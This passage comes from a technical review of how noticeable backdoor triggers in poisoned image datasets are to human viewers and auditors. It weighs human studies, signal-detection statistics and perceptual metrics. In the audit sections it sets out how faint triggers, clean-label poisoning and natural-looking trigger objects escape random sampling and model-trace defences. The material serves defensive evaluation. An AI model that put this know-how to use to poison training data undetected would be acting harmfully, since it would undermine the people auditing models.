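|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 1.23 (WaNet) | 27% | 19% | 43% |
| 3 (roughly a patch) | 7% | 2% | 5% |

If Xiang and colleagues' participants had been as good at spotting the trigger as Nguyen and Tran's were at spotting WaNet's warp, the fooling rate would have been about 43%. Their trigger would then look stealthier than WaNet's, which had a fooling rate of 28%, even though viewers were equally good at seeing both. If viewers with the same ability chose between two pictures, the rate would be only 19%. They would probably do better still if the pictures were versions of the same scene, as in the Megatron test, because they could compare them directly.

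Papers also use the term for different calculations. Nguyen and Tran count wrong answers about single pictures, while Xiang and colleagues count groups in which someone picked the wrong picture. Gong and colleagues report an identification rate, the share of correct answers, so a lower rate is better for the attacker.

Some tests cannot yield a d′. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024), 22 people saw equal numbers of poisoned pictures from several attacks. The paper reports the share of pictures that people took for poisoned, which is a hit rate, but no false-alarm rate. Suppose people called 30% of an attack's pictures poisoned. If they would also have called 30% of clean pictures poisoned, the trigger was invisible to them. If they would have called only 2% of clean pictures poisoned, they could often see it. Such a test can rank attacks that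 people judge in the same session, but it cannot show that any of them is invisible.

*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) has the same limitation. It tests 3D shapes made of points rather than pictures. Twenty computer science students or graduates saw a clean shape together with five altered versions of it, one per attack, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to have been modified. The paper's new attack had the lowest average rating. Since all five versions had been modified, the ratings show which alteration looked least suspicious, but not whether people would have rated an unaltered copy any lower.

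Other researchers have judged the images themselves. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) has a section called "Visual Inspection Experiments", but it describes no participants. The researchers compare example pictures and find that WaNet bends the edges of circles, triangles and diamonds, while their own pictures look more natural. Their remark about WaNet agrees with what trained participants noticed, but their judgement of their own trigger has no such support.

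### Few pictures and repeated answers

The 2,000 answers in the WaNet test come from 40 people and only 25 warped signs, so they are not independent. If one sign has an obviously crooked edge, most people will notice it, and asking another 40 people about the same sign reveals little about other signs.

A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a set of repeated answers is worth:

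effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of answers per picture, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one picture are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different pictures, and 1 if everyone always agrees. None of the studies reports ρ. If it were 0.1, the 1,000 answers about warped signs would carry as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 204, independent answers.

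This has little effect on the main finding about WaNet. The 95% confidence interval for d′ would run from about 1.11 to 1.35 with 1,000 independent answers for each kind of sign, and from about 0.96 to 1.50 with the equivalent of 204, which is still far from zero. Answers from the same person also resemble each other, so the true interval is probably even wider.

It matters more for triggers that nobody seemed to see. The same assumption gives BppAttack an interval from about −0.21 to 0.27. At the upper end, people would judge about 55% of pictures correctly, so the study does not rule out a weak ability to see the trigger. The harness test used only 10 generated pictures, and its interval reaches 0.32.

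Failing to find an effect therefore doesn't show that there is none. To show that a trigger is practically invisible, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a d′ counts as negligible, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one. None of these papers sets such a limit. Xiang and colleagues call their result "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing", but they don't describe a statistical test or give a margin of error.

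Their study nevertheless has the most precise result. If the 4,000 answers for the Cars dataset were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 78.2% to 80.7%. Even the lower end corresponds to a d′ below 0.1. The study also used 200 poisoned pictures per dataset, so its result depends much less on a few examples than those of other studies, which used 10 or 25.

Average accuracy can also stay near chance when one viewer is exceptional. If 39 people guess and one answers every question correctly, overall accuracy rises from 50% to 51.25%, which a study with 2,000 answers could not reliably distinguish from chance. But a company that employs that one person to check pictures would find the trigger. Similarly, one obvious picture among 25 triggered ones raises the hit rate by only two percentage points. The papers give averages over all participants, so readers cannot check for either case.

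### Effort, incentives and screens

Someone who clicks at random gets the same result as someone who can't see the trigger, so a test of a faint trigger needs some evidence that the participants were trying. Wang, Zhai and Ma have such evidence if the same 40 people judged every attack, as the paper suggests, because participants missed only 4.2% of the patches and 1.7% of the SIG stripes.

Xiang and colleagues tested only their own trigger. Their participants may have looked carefully and found nothing, or grown bored partway through the 600 groups. Including an easy-to-spot trigger in some groups would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The LIRA test has the same weakness if the researchers did copy the figures for the other attacks.

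Every human study here comes from researchers who were proposing an attack. They chose the trigger's strength, the pictures and the participants, and a result near chance helped their case. Even an honest team can weaken a trigger until its own members no longer notice it, then run the formal test, and a team whose trigger fails may leave the test out of the paper. BppAttack, LIRA, InvLBA and the natural object all scored near chance when their inventors tested them. Of the four, only BppAttack was also tested by another of these teams, which found a d′ of 1.64, compared with 0.03 in the original test.

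Some features of the tests probably made triggers easier to notice than they would be in practice. Participants knew that there was a trigger and had learned what to look for. A guard or passer-by who expects nothing unusual would probably notice less. In the WaNet test, half of the pictures were triggered, far more than an inspector would normally find in a real dataset. The set also included the original of every warped sign, so participants who remembered a sign could compare its two versions.

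The size of the pictures on the screen could make the triggers easier or harder to notice. GTSRB photographs range from 32×32 to 250×250 pixels, and the networks in the WaNet and BppAttack experiments used 32×32 versions. Nguyen and Tran do not say which version their participants saw or how large it appeared. At 96 pixels per inch, which is common for desktop monitors, a 32-pixel-wide picture shown at its original size is about 8.5 millimetres wide. A slightly bent edge would be hard to see at that size, but much easier to see if the picture filled the screen.

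For BppAttack, how the software enlarges the image also matters. A viewer may see the speckle that dithering leaves if each pixel becomes a solid square, but blending neighbouring pixels smoothly may remove much of it. Two studies could therefore show the same image file to equally careful people and get different results.

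## How well do the metrics predict what people notice?

The most direct test would compute the metrics on the triggered pictures that people judged, which Nguyen and Tran did not do. They print PSNR and LPIPS beside example warps of several strengths, but they give no scores for the four older triggers or for the 25 traffic signs in their human test. They calculated the printed scores at 224×224 pixels, while their networks received the signs at 32×32. Comparing the metrics with human judgments of triggers therefore requires human results from one paper and scores from another.

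Researchers have run larger studies on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes to fool a trained model. These attacks need no poisoned training data or backdoor, but their designers also want to avoid notice and rely on the same metrics.

### Trigger scores beside human results

The table combines scores that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with results from two human tests on traffic signs. In the last two columns, d′ measures how well people could tell triggered signs from clean ones, where 0 means they could not.

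| Trigger | L1 | L∞ | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | d′ in the WaNet test | d′ in the BppAttack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.2 | 0.811 | 25.8 dB | 0.956 | 0.0044 | 2.91 | 3.29 |
| Blend | 230 | 0.191 | 21.0 dB | 0.784 | 0.0483 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 0.173 | 31.5 dB | 0.978 | 0.0043 | 1.23 | 0.98 |

The scores and the human results come from different images. One set is from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the other shows traffic signs. The researchers may also have used different patches, overlays and strengths. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

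The patch and the warp are about equally close to the original by SSIM and LPIPS, and their LPIPS values differ by only 2%. But people found the patch much easier to spot.

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS rank the three triggers in the same order as people did, with the warp hardest to see and Blend easiest, although the human results for Blend and the patch are too close to separate reliably. BppAttack, with a PSNR of 40.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.0002, also fits the pattern, because people in its inventors' test could not see it. However, four triggers would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24.

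The gaps between scores also don't match those between the human results. LPIPS is eleven times as high for Blend as for the patch, yet people spotted the two almost equally well. L1 even ranks the triggers in the wrong order, with the patch closest to the original.

The metric and human rankings no longer match in the later test by Wang, Chen and colleagues, who apparently used larger photographs of dogs. Their participants detected BppAttack (d′ of 1.64) more easily than WaNet (0.76). Imagenette is the closest match among the datasets that Tajalli and colleagues scored, and all six metrics (L1, L2, L∞, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS) rated BppAttack closer to the original than WaNet on it. The different pictures or attack settings may explain the mismatch.

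### Equally visible changes can have very different scores

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked people to find the just-noticeable difference, the point at which a change becomes visible. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time. They could go back to the original at any time, and they submitted the picture as soon as it looked different.

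This design does not require choosing a threshold in advance. If a metric measures visibility, all the changes that people can barely notice in a given photograph should have the same score, whatever that score is.

Every participant went through ten kinds of change on each of the three photographs. Two kinds came from standard attacks. The researchers designed the other eight to test all Lp distances at once. In these, a fixed set of pixel values moves by the same number of steps on the 0-to-255 scale, with dark values going up and light values going down. If s values each move by a steps, the Lp distance is:

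Lp = (s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

Two changes with the same s and a therefore have the same Lp distance for every p. If people notice one at a lower strength than the other, no choice of p can predict that difference.

In the cat picture, people noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at a median strength of 37 steps. When the changes were scattered over the picture, the median was 62 steps. If the two changes had been equally visible, a gap this large would have arisen by chance only about once in 100,000 experiments.

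Colour also mattered. On the panda, people needed 57.5 steps to notice a change to 288 scattered red values, but only 31 steps to notice a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values.

A change could be harder to notice when it covered more of the picture. People detected a change to a central square of the panda picture at 6 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5 steps. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

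Equally visible changes can have very different scores, as converting some of the medians to PSNR shows. All the photographs were 299×299 pixels, so picture size does not affect the comparison.

| Photograph | Change | Median strength when just noticeable | PSNR at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Block of 8×12 pixels | 35 steps | 46.9 dB |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 steps | 46.5 dB |
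| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 steps | 42.0 dB |
| Panda | Square of 101×101 pixels | 6 steps | 42.0 dB |
| Macaw | Noise from an attack called PGD | Varies by pixel | 42.0 dB |
| Cat | Square of 101×101 pixels | 12 steps | 36.0 dB |
| Macaw | Whole picture | 8.5 steps | 29.5 dB |
| Panda | Whole picture | 9.5 steps | 28.6 dB |

The typical participant could only just see each change in this table, yet the PSNRs span 18 dB. A researcher who required at least 30 dB would reject the whole-picture changes, although people barely noticed them. The researcher would also accept the small block on the cat at up to 246 steps, seven times its just-noticeable strength and nearly the full range from black to white.

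SSIM also did not consistently predict when people would notice a change. On the panda, people noticed the whole-picture change at a different SSIM value than they noticed the FGSM noise. FGSM is an attack that moves almost every pixel value up or down by the same amount.

Sen and colleagues also measured the distance between a neural network's responses to the two pictures. On the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots and 13.6 for just-noticeable PGD noise. They used only the network's last hidden layer. LPIPS is a similar measure that combines several layers, so it might have done better.

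Among the metrics, L3 varied least across just-noticeable changes. It gives large changes more weight than L2 does but less than L∞. L3 still varied considerably, and papers don't usually report it. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks, 27 of which used Lp distances. About half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none provided evidence that the distances match human perception.

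The study's main weakness is that it used only three photographs. Its participants seem to have paid attention, since the researchers recruited 68 people online and kept only the 42 who passed all four checks. In each check, a photograph suddenly turned very noisy, and participants had to submit it within two steps of the change.

### Why other studies found high correlations

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) found much better agreement between metrics and people. The researchers applied six attacks, at five strengths each, to 12 photographs, producing 360 altered pictures. Eighteen people saw each altered picture beside its original and rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). A picture's average rating is its mean opinion score.

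In a much larger study published in 2025, *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues used 400 photographs and twelve attacks to make 10,586 pairs of original and altered pictures. Sixty observers took part in four groups, so 15 people judged each pair.

Both teams calculated the rank and linear correlations between the metrics and the mean opinion scores. Linear correlation shows how closely two measures follow a straight line.

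| Metric | Linear, 360 pictures | Rank, 360 pictures | Linear, 10,586 pairs | Rank, 10,586 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.137 | 0.182 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.292 | 0.657 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that Lp distances are unsuitable and that image-quality metrics should replace them. Their results support this for L∞ but not for L2, which has a higher rank correlation than SSIM. L2 ties with PSNR in rank correlation, as it always does when the images are the same size. PSNR has a better linear correlation because its decibel scale happens to follow the ratings more closely.

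The choice of attacks affects these results most clearly for L0, the number of altered values. Its rank correlation is 0.915 in the smaller study and 0.182 in the larger one.

All six attacks in the smaller study use the classifier's gradient, which measures how changing each pixel value would affect the classifier's error. These attacks tend to produce fine noise. L0 rose with attack strength, probably because stronger attacks altered more values.

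Liu and colleagues also included attacks that greatly change a few pixels, attacks that change square blocks, and attacks that use a neural network to generate the change. L0 counts how many pixels changed, so it is low for a few glaring pixels and high for an invisible change to the whole picture.

PSNR is a better predictor, but it can also rank images wrongly when they have been changed in different ways. Liu and colleagues show two altered versions of the same picture, one with FGSM noise and one in which an attack mainly moved the pixels. The noisy version has the better PSNR (28.4 dB, compared with 27.4), but observers rated it worse (0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.58).

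A metric can correlate well with ratings even if it compares different kinds of change badly. Fezza and colleagues' strongest FGSM setting was 200 times as strong as their weakest, a difference of about 46 dB in PSNR. Over a range that wide, any score that worsens with strength will agree with people most of the time.

The correlation between PSNR and visibility depends partly on the range of PSNR tested. Suppose people are 12 dB more sensitive to one kind of change than to another, which is about the gap between PGD noise and the whole-picture change on the macaw, and that visibility otherwise depends only on PSNR. If a researcher tests equal numbers of both kinds, spread evenly over the same range, the linear correlation is 0.91 when the range is 46 dB wide and 0.36 when it is 8 dB wide, although PSNR is equally inaccurate about the two kinds of change in both cases. Lin and colleagues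 used an 8 dB range, 26 to 34 dB, taken from earlier work on invisible backdoors.

Correlations for ordinary image damage, such as blur and compression, suggest the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues list rank correlations for four older databases of rated pictures.

| Database | Kinds of distortion | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 5 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| CSIQ | 6 | 0.810 | 0.865 | 0.903 |
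| TID2013 | 24 | 0.687 | 0.727 | 0.670 |
| PIPAL | 40 | 0.255 | 0.340 | 0.843 |

PSNR and SSIM predict people's ratings less well on databases with more types of distortion. LPIPS improves again on PIPAL, possibly because PIPAL includes the output of image-restoration programs and the human judgements used to train LPIPS covered similar images. The databases also differ in their photographs and rating methods, so the number of distortion types may not explain the whole decline.

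### How the larger study scored invisible changes

PSNR's correlation of 0.885 may overstate how well it predicts visibility, because of how Liu and colleagues scored faint changes. Observers had five seconds to find a difference between the two pictures. If they found one easily, they rated how annoying it was on a scale from 0 to just under 80.

People who saw no difference between the two pictures opened a grey map of the differences. They amplified it by a factor of 5, then 10, 15 and 20, until they could see something. A change that became visible at a factor of 5 scored 80, and one that stayed hidden at 20 scored 100.

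The top fifth of the scale therefore measures the size of pixel differences that people failed to see in the pictures. PSNR also measures the size of pixel differences, so this procedure probably favours PSNR.

The averages may also leave out the opinions of sharp-eyed observers. Liu and colleagues write that they discarded any score outside the 95% confidence interval of the average for that picture. With 15 scores, this interval extends only about half a standard deviation either side of the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the rule would remove about 61% of them, including those of anyone who saw much more than the others.

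Their table of correlations has no row for LPIPS, so it does not show whether LPIPS would have beaten PSNR on these pictures.

### LPIPS and the share of people who notice

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested LPIPS by asking people online whether two pictures shown one after the other were the same or different. They used the same timing that Zhang and colleagues had used to check LPIPS.

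The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The table shows how often people answered "different". They also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, so only the excess over that figure suggests that they saw a difference.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with an L∞ limit | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Noise with an L2 limit | 8% | 12% | 51% |
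| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small shifts of pixels (StAdv) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD, with an LPIPS limit | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian attack, with an LPIPS limit | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues averaged the LPIPS distances and compared each average with the share of "different" answers. The linear correlation was 0.94 for the AlexNet version of LPIPS. L2 did worse than even a version of LPIPS with an untrained network.

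This is better evidence for LPIPS than a correlation with quality ratings would be, because the participants reported whether they saw a difference. It covers noise, moved pixels and recolouring. But the correlation of 0.94 is between averages over many pictures, which smooth out the differences between, for example, a clear sky and a patch of grass. It does not show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular picture.

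The last two attacks in the table also differed in how often people noticed them, even with the same LPIPS limit. At medium strength, both had a limit of 0.5, but people noticed a difference in 9% of pairs for Perceptual PGD and 27% for the other attack. Some of this gap may arise because the limit is a maximum, and Perceptual PGD may have stayed further below it.

Laidlaw and colleagues' limit of 0.5 is on a different scale from the LPIPS cut-off of 0.5 in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They left out the fitted channel weights and took the square root of the usual sum, so their 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 in the usual sum without the weights.

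Their results for noise with an L∞ limit are also relevant to the PSNR cut-offs in attack papers. At the large setting, no value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255, so the PSNR was at least 30.1 dB. That meets the default minimum of 30 dB that Lin and colleagues chose for their "imperceptible" trigger. Yet people called 39% of those pairs different after seeing each picture for only one second. At the medium setting, with changes of up to 4 steps and a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB, they called 11% of pairs different.

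### Which results apply to patches, warps and overlays?

None of these four studies tested a backdoor trigger. Their results are most useful for triggers that resemble the changes they did test.

**Patches.** Sen and colleagues provide the closest evidence on patch triggers because they used solid blocks of changed pixels. People noticed the 8×12 block on the cat at 35 steps, while the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 changes at least one value by about 207 steps. People may need a stronger change to notice a smaller patch in the corner of a small image, but 207 steps is about six times the change they noticed on the cat.

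The high correlations from Fezza and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues don't apply to patches, since neither team tested any. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude patch attacks from the changes their LPIPS limit is meant to describe, because a patch may be plainly visible. LPIPS can therefore do well in their study and still give a patch and a warp almost the same score.

**Warps.** LPIPS tracked how often people noticed the attacks, including StAdv, which moves pixels as WaNet does. This makes LPIPS a reasonable choice for comparing weaker and stronger versions of WaNet. StAdv is an imperfect match for WaNet, though, because it computes new shifts for every picture, while WaNet applies one smooth warp to all of them.

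PSNR is a poorer choice for comparing a warp with noise, as Liu and colleagues' example shows. The example uses only one pair of pictures, but it fits the earlier findings on small shifts.

In the study by Sen and colleagues, people noticed whole-picture changes, the nearest equivalent to overlays, at 8.5 steps on the macaw and 9.5 on the panda. The Blend overlay on CIFAR-10 makes a typical change of about 23 steps, so it should be visible, and people did spot it easily on traffic signs.

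It is harder to judge from these studies whether people would notice a fainter overlay. Hello Kitty and the wavy stripes of SIG have recognisable shapes, while the whole-picture change only moved pixel values towards mid-grey. People might notice a familiar outline at a strength where they would miss a general loss of contrast.

BppAttack, which reduces an image's colour depth, changes pixel values by at most about 5 steps. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called 11% of image pairs different when adversarial noise changed values by up to 4 steps, and 39% when it changed them by up to 8, so few people should notice BppAttack at a glance. This agrees with the test by BppAttack's inventors but not with the later test. Participants in the later test knew what to look for, and the speckle from dithering may be easier to find than adversarial noise.

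Image size limits all these comparisons. Liu and colleagues excluded photographs smaller than 300×300 pixels because people find them hard to judge, but many backdoor experiments use 32×32-pixel images.

In all four studies, people could also compare the altered picture with the original, side by side, by going back to it, or after a short blank. Participants in the WaNet and BppAttack tests judged one picture at a time. A slight recolouring may be obvious beside the original but look normal alone, while a bright square in the corner looks odd either way. A metric could therefore match the results of Laidlaw and colleagues exactly and still misrank how noticeable triggers are to someone who has never seen the originals.

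## Would someone auditing a dataset notice the poisoned images?

A data auditor has a harder task than the participants in the human tests, with only the labels as an extra clue. The auditor has to check a whole training set, in which perhaps only one picture in several hundred is poisoned, without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

An auditor may well check only a sample of a dataset because there are so many pictures. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would fill about 26 full-HD screens if laid out side by side at their original size, but a 3×3-pixel patch would then be less than a millimetre wide on a typical monitor. Enlarging the pictures and looking at each for three seconds would take about 42 hours.

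### Checking a random sample

Poisoning 0.3% of a dataset's images can be enough for a working backdoor. At that rate, which is 150 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, Tajalli and colleagues got WaNet's warp to succeed 91.7% of the time.

The auditor draws 500 images at random. On average, 1.5 of them are poisoned, but the chance that none are is:

(1 − 0.003)^500 ≈ 0.22

In 22% of audits, then, the auditor never sees a poisoned image, and it makes no difference how visible the trigger is.

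Now suppose the trigger is WaNet's warp, and the auditor is as good at spotting it as the people Nguyen and Tran tested, who caught 61.4% of warped signs. The chance of flagging at least one poisoned image is:

1 − (1 − 0.003 × 0.614)^500 ≈ 0.60

However, those people also flagged 17.4% of the clean signs. At these rates, the auditor would flag about 87 clean images in the sample and, on average, 0.9 poisoned ones. A flagged image is 3.5 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random, but its probability of being poisoned is still only about 1%, up from 0.3%.

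An auditor who expects very little poison would probably flag fewer images. The table includes a cautious auditor who is equally good at seeing the warp (a d′ of 1.23) but flags only 1% of clean images.

| Trigger and auditor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of flagging a poisoned image | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 75% | 30 |
| WaNet | 61.4% | 17.4% | 60% | 87 |
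| WaNet, cautious auditor | 14% | 1% | 18% | 5 |

The cautious auditor has only five false alarms to look into but misses the attack in more than four audits out of five.

An auditor misses even the patch a quarter of the time, mostly because the sample contains no poisoned image. A patch is easier to confirm than a warp because it looks the same in every poisoned image. The sample contains two or more poisoned images 44% of the time, and a second identical square in the same corner is hard to dismiss as a flaw in the photograph. A repeated warp is harder to recognise because it bends a different scene each time.

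A larger sample makes the auditor more likely to catch a warped image, but it also produces more false alarms. To have a 95% chance of flagging at least one warped image, the less cautious auditor would have to check about 1,600 images and wrongly flag about 280 of them.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the hit rates come from people who knew which trigger to look for and were judging traffic signs.

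A faint trigger can also force the attacker to poison more images, which makes a random sample more likely to include one. Turner and colleagues tried weaker versions of their black-and-white corner pattern with "dog" as the target class. The full-strength pattern worked with 75 poisoned images, but the weaker ones needed about 300. A random sample of 500 images would miss all 75 about 47% of the time, and all 300 about 5% of the time.

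Tajalli and colleagues also had difficulty training networks to learn the faint triggers of WaNet and BppAttack from few examples on CIFAR-10, so they raised the lower of their two poisoning rates from 0.3% to 2%. At 2%, a sample of 500 images would contain about ten poisoned ones.

### Labels that do not match the picture

The sampling example assumes that the auditor looks only at the pixels. WaNet also changes the labels, so the auditor could notice a frog labelled "airplane" without noticing the warp. Full-reference metrics don't measure this kind of visibility because they don't use the labels.

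Software can help by choosing which images to check. When Turner and colleagues used a classifier to rank the images in a dataset by how badly their labels fit, about 20 of the 300 worst fits were poisoned. An auditor picking at random would have to check about 10,000 images to find that many.

The ranking still missed about 80 of the 100 poisoned images, but the 20 or so it found may be enough to reveal what they have in common, such as a pattern in the corner. A single wrong label would be much weaker evidence of poisoning, since ordinary datasets contain labeling mistakes. Several images from unrelated classes that all carry the same wrong label would be more suspicious.

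Turner and colleagues used this test to argue for clean-label attacks. Their version, the label-consistent attack, distorts each picture slightly before adding the trigger.

They limited the distortion to an L2 distance of 300 on the 0-to-255 scale. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this limit allows a typical change of about 5 steps per value, or a PSNR of 33.5 dB before the trigger is added. They chose the limit by looking at examples. Every picture they inspected still matched its label, but they did not ask anyone else to check.

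With only 75 of these images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes. The attack was far weaker without the distortion. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, only one of the ten classes exceeded 50% success.

The distorted images might still rank high on a list of images whose labels fit badly, since the distortion is meant to confuse classifiers. But an auditor who opened one would see a bird labelled "bird" and might well move on. The ranking also has to come from a classifier not trained on the suspect data. Turner and colleagues found that a network trained on the poisoned set fitted the poisoned images as well as the clean ones, and often better, because it had learned to use the trigger.

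### Visible objects that look ordinary

An attacker can also choose a trigger that people see but have no reason to question. Wang and colleagues ask a language model which common objects would look natural with the classes in a dataset, then test the suggestions on sample pictures. People could not tell the group's generated dog harnesses from real ones.

This attack also changes the labels, and whether an auditor notices depends on what the pictures show. One dataset contains 15 breeds of dog, and the attacker relabels every poisoned picture "Maltese dog". Someone who doesn't know the breeds could easily miss the error. In a second dataset, the attacker adds nuts to photographs of food and labels those photographs "Bread". The wrong label should be easier to catch there when the picture shows a different dish.

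If a trigger object suits only some classes, the attacker can add it to just those. Wang and colleagues tried this on a mixture of animals and vehicles, adding a dog collar only to the animals because it would look absurd on a vehicle. The backdoor still worked well on the classes that had received the trigger.

A poisoned dataset can look strange even when each picture looks natural. If 5% of the dog photographs were poisoned and the classes were roughly equal in size, more than 40% of the pictures labelled "Maltese dog" would contain the trigger object, a red flower. An auditor browsing that class would see red flowers repeatedly, many of them beside dogs of other breeds.

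The effect is even more extreme in the face-recognition experiment. Its training set has about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people, or about 47 each. Poisoning 1% of it adds about 5,000 photographs to one person's folder, all showing the same kind of accessory. Counting the files in each folder would expose the attack.

### Checking one class at a time

An auditor can use this concentration by sorting the images by class. How much this helps depends on the number of classes. In the earlier example of 150 poisoned images among 50,000, suppose the attacker takes all 150 from other classes and gives them the target label.

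| Dataset | Clean images in the target class | Share of the class that is poisoned | Share flagged at WaNet's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 23% | 27.6% |

In an untouched class, the same auditor would flag 17.4% of the pictures. The difference on CIFAR-10 is only 1.3 percentage points, which variation between classes could easily hide, since some objects look more bent than others. The difference on CIFAR-100 is about ten points and should stand out. But the auditor doesn't know the target class, so they might have to check most of the dataset to find it.

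Clean-label attacks also concentrate the poison, because they can use only pictures that already belong to the target class. At the higher of their two poisoning rates, Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.7% of CIFAR-100 and 0.4% of Tiny-ImageNet. Since one class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet, the trigger appeared on 70% and 80% of the target class, respectively. A faint pattern on most of a class may be hard to recognise as an addition, since the auditor has few clean examples from that class for comparison.

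### Traces inside the trained model

An auditor can also train a network on the suspect data and examine how it processes the images. This might clearly reveal a trigger that people can hardly see. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks left in two parts of the network.

A picture's features are the numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for it. One measure of these features, the silhouette score, shows whether poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups. It is close to 1 if the groups are well apart and around 0 if they are mixed together. Another measure is how far the trigger shifts the features of test pictures.

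The second part is the network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. One measure is an upper limit on how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input. Another is how much a channel's response changes when the trigger is present. A backdoor that depends on a few unusually sensitive channels scores high on both.

Triggers that changed the image less did not leave smaller traces in the network. The image metrics had an average rank correlation of −0.09 with the feature measures and −0.28 with the parameter measures. A positive correlation would have meant that fainter triggers also tend to be better hidden inside the model.

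When Tajalli and colleagues pooled the four datasets, the correlations were −0.11 for features (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.24) and −0.24 for parameters (−0.41 to 0.07). Both intervals include zero, so the results don't establish that fainter triggers leave larger traces, but they do make a strong positive correlation unlikely.

The next table gives each attack's average position within a dataset, where 0 is the smallest change or trace and 1 the largest.

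| Attack | Change to the image | Trace in the features | Trace in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack changes the image least, but its traces in the model are about as large as those of the plain BadNets patch. Narcissus changes the image more but leaves smaller traces in the model. DFST changes the image a lot and also leaves a large trace in the features, so changing the image more does not always mean leaving a smaller trace.

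BppAttack made the smallest changes to each image, yet it could still succeed nearly 100% of the time when enough images were poisoned. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet left the smallest trace in the model's features, but it succeeded only 41.6% of the time, so the network may not have fully learned the backdoor.

An auditor may not be able to find even a large trace. Almost all of these measures require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which the auditor is trying to find. Only the limit on channel sensitivity can be calculated from the network's parameters alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 6.09 for a clean network, 6.33 for WaNet and 9.42 for BppAttack. Retraining alone typically changes this limit by about 17%, so only BppAttack's value stands out.

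Tajalli and colleagues also tested ten existing defences. How well the defences worked depended on the attack, and no measure predicted which attacks would evade all ten. Defences that examine features tended to do better against attacks that left larger traces in the features, and defences that repair parameters tended to do better against attacks that left larger traces in the parameters.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (November 2025) compares attacks by how the network learns. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At several points in training, the researchers estimate the mutual information between the last hidden layer and the input picture, and between that layer and the network's prediction. They combine the differences between the target class and the average of the other classes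 into one score. A low score means the network learns the target class much like any other.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, the visible BadNets patch scored 0.282 and the nearly invisible FTrojan scored 0.550. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* therefore describes BadNets, which had the lower score, as the stealthier attack from the model's side. Most of the gap came from the prediction part of the score, which was 0.174 for BadNets and 0.683 for FTrojan. The input part was almost the same for both.

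The researchers' explanation is that the network quickly learns the simple patch but also keeps information about the rest of the picture, as it does for clean images. With the Blend overlay, it keeps little except the trigger.

The gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests. FTrojan was scored in only one setting, and the results have no margins of error. BadNets also did not always score best. The label-consistent attack scored lower on CIFAR-10 with less poison (0.465 compared with 0.480) and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers (0.493 compared with 0.532), though its poisoning rate was different.

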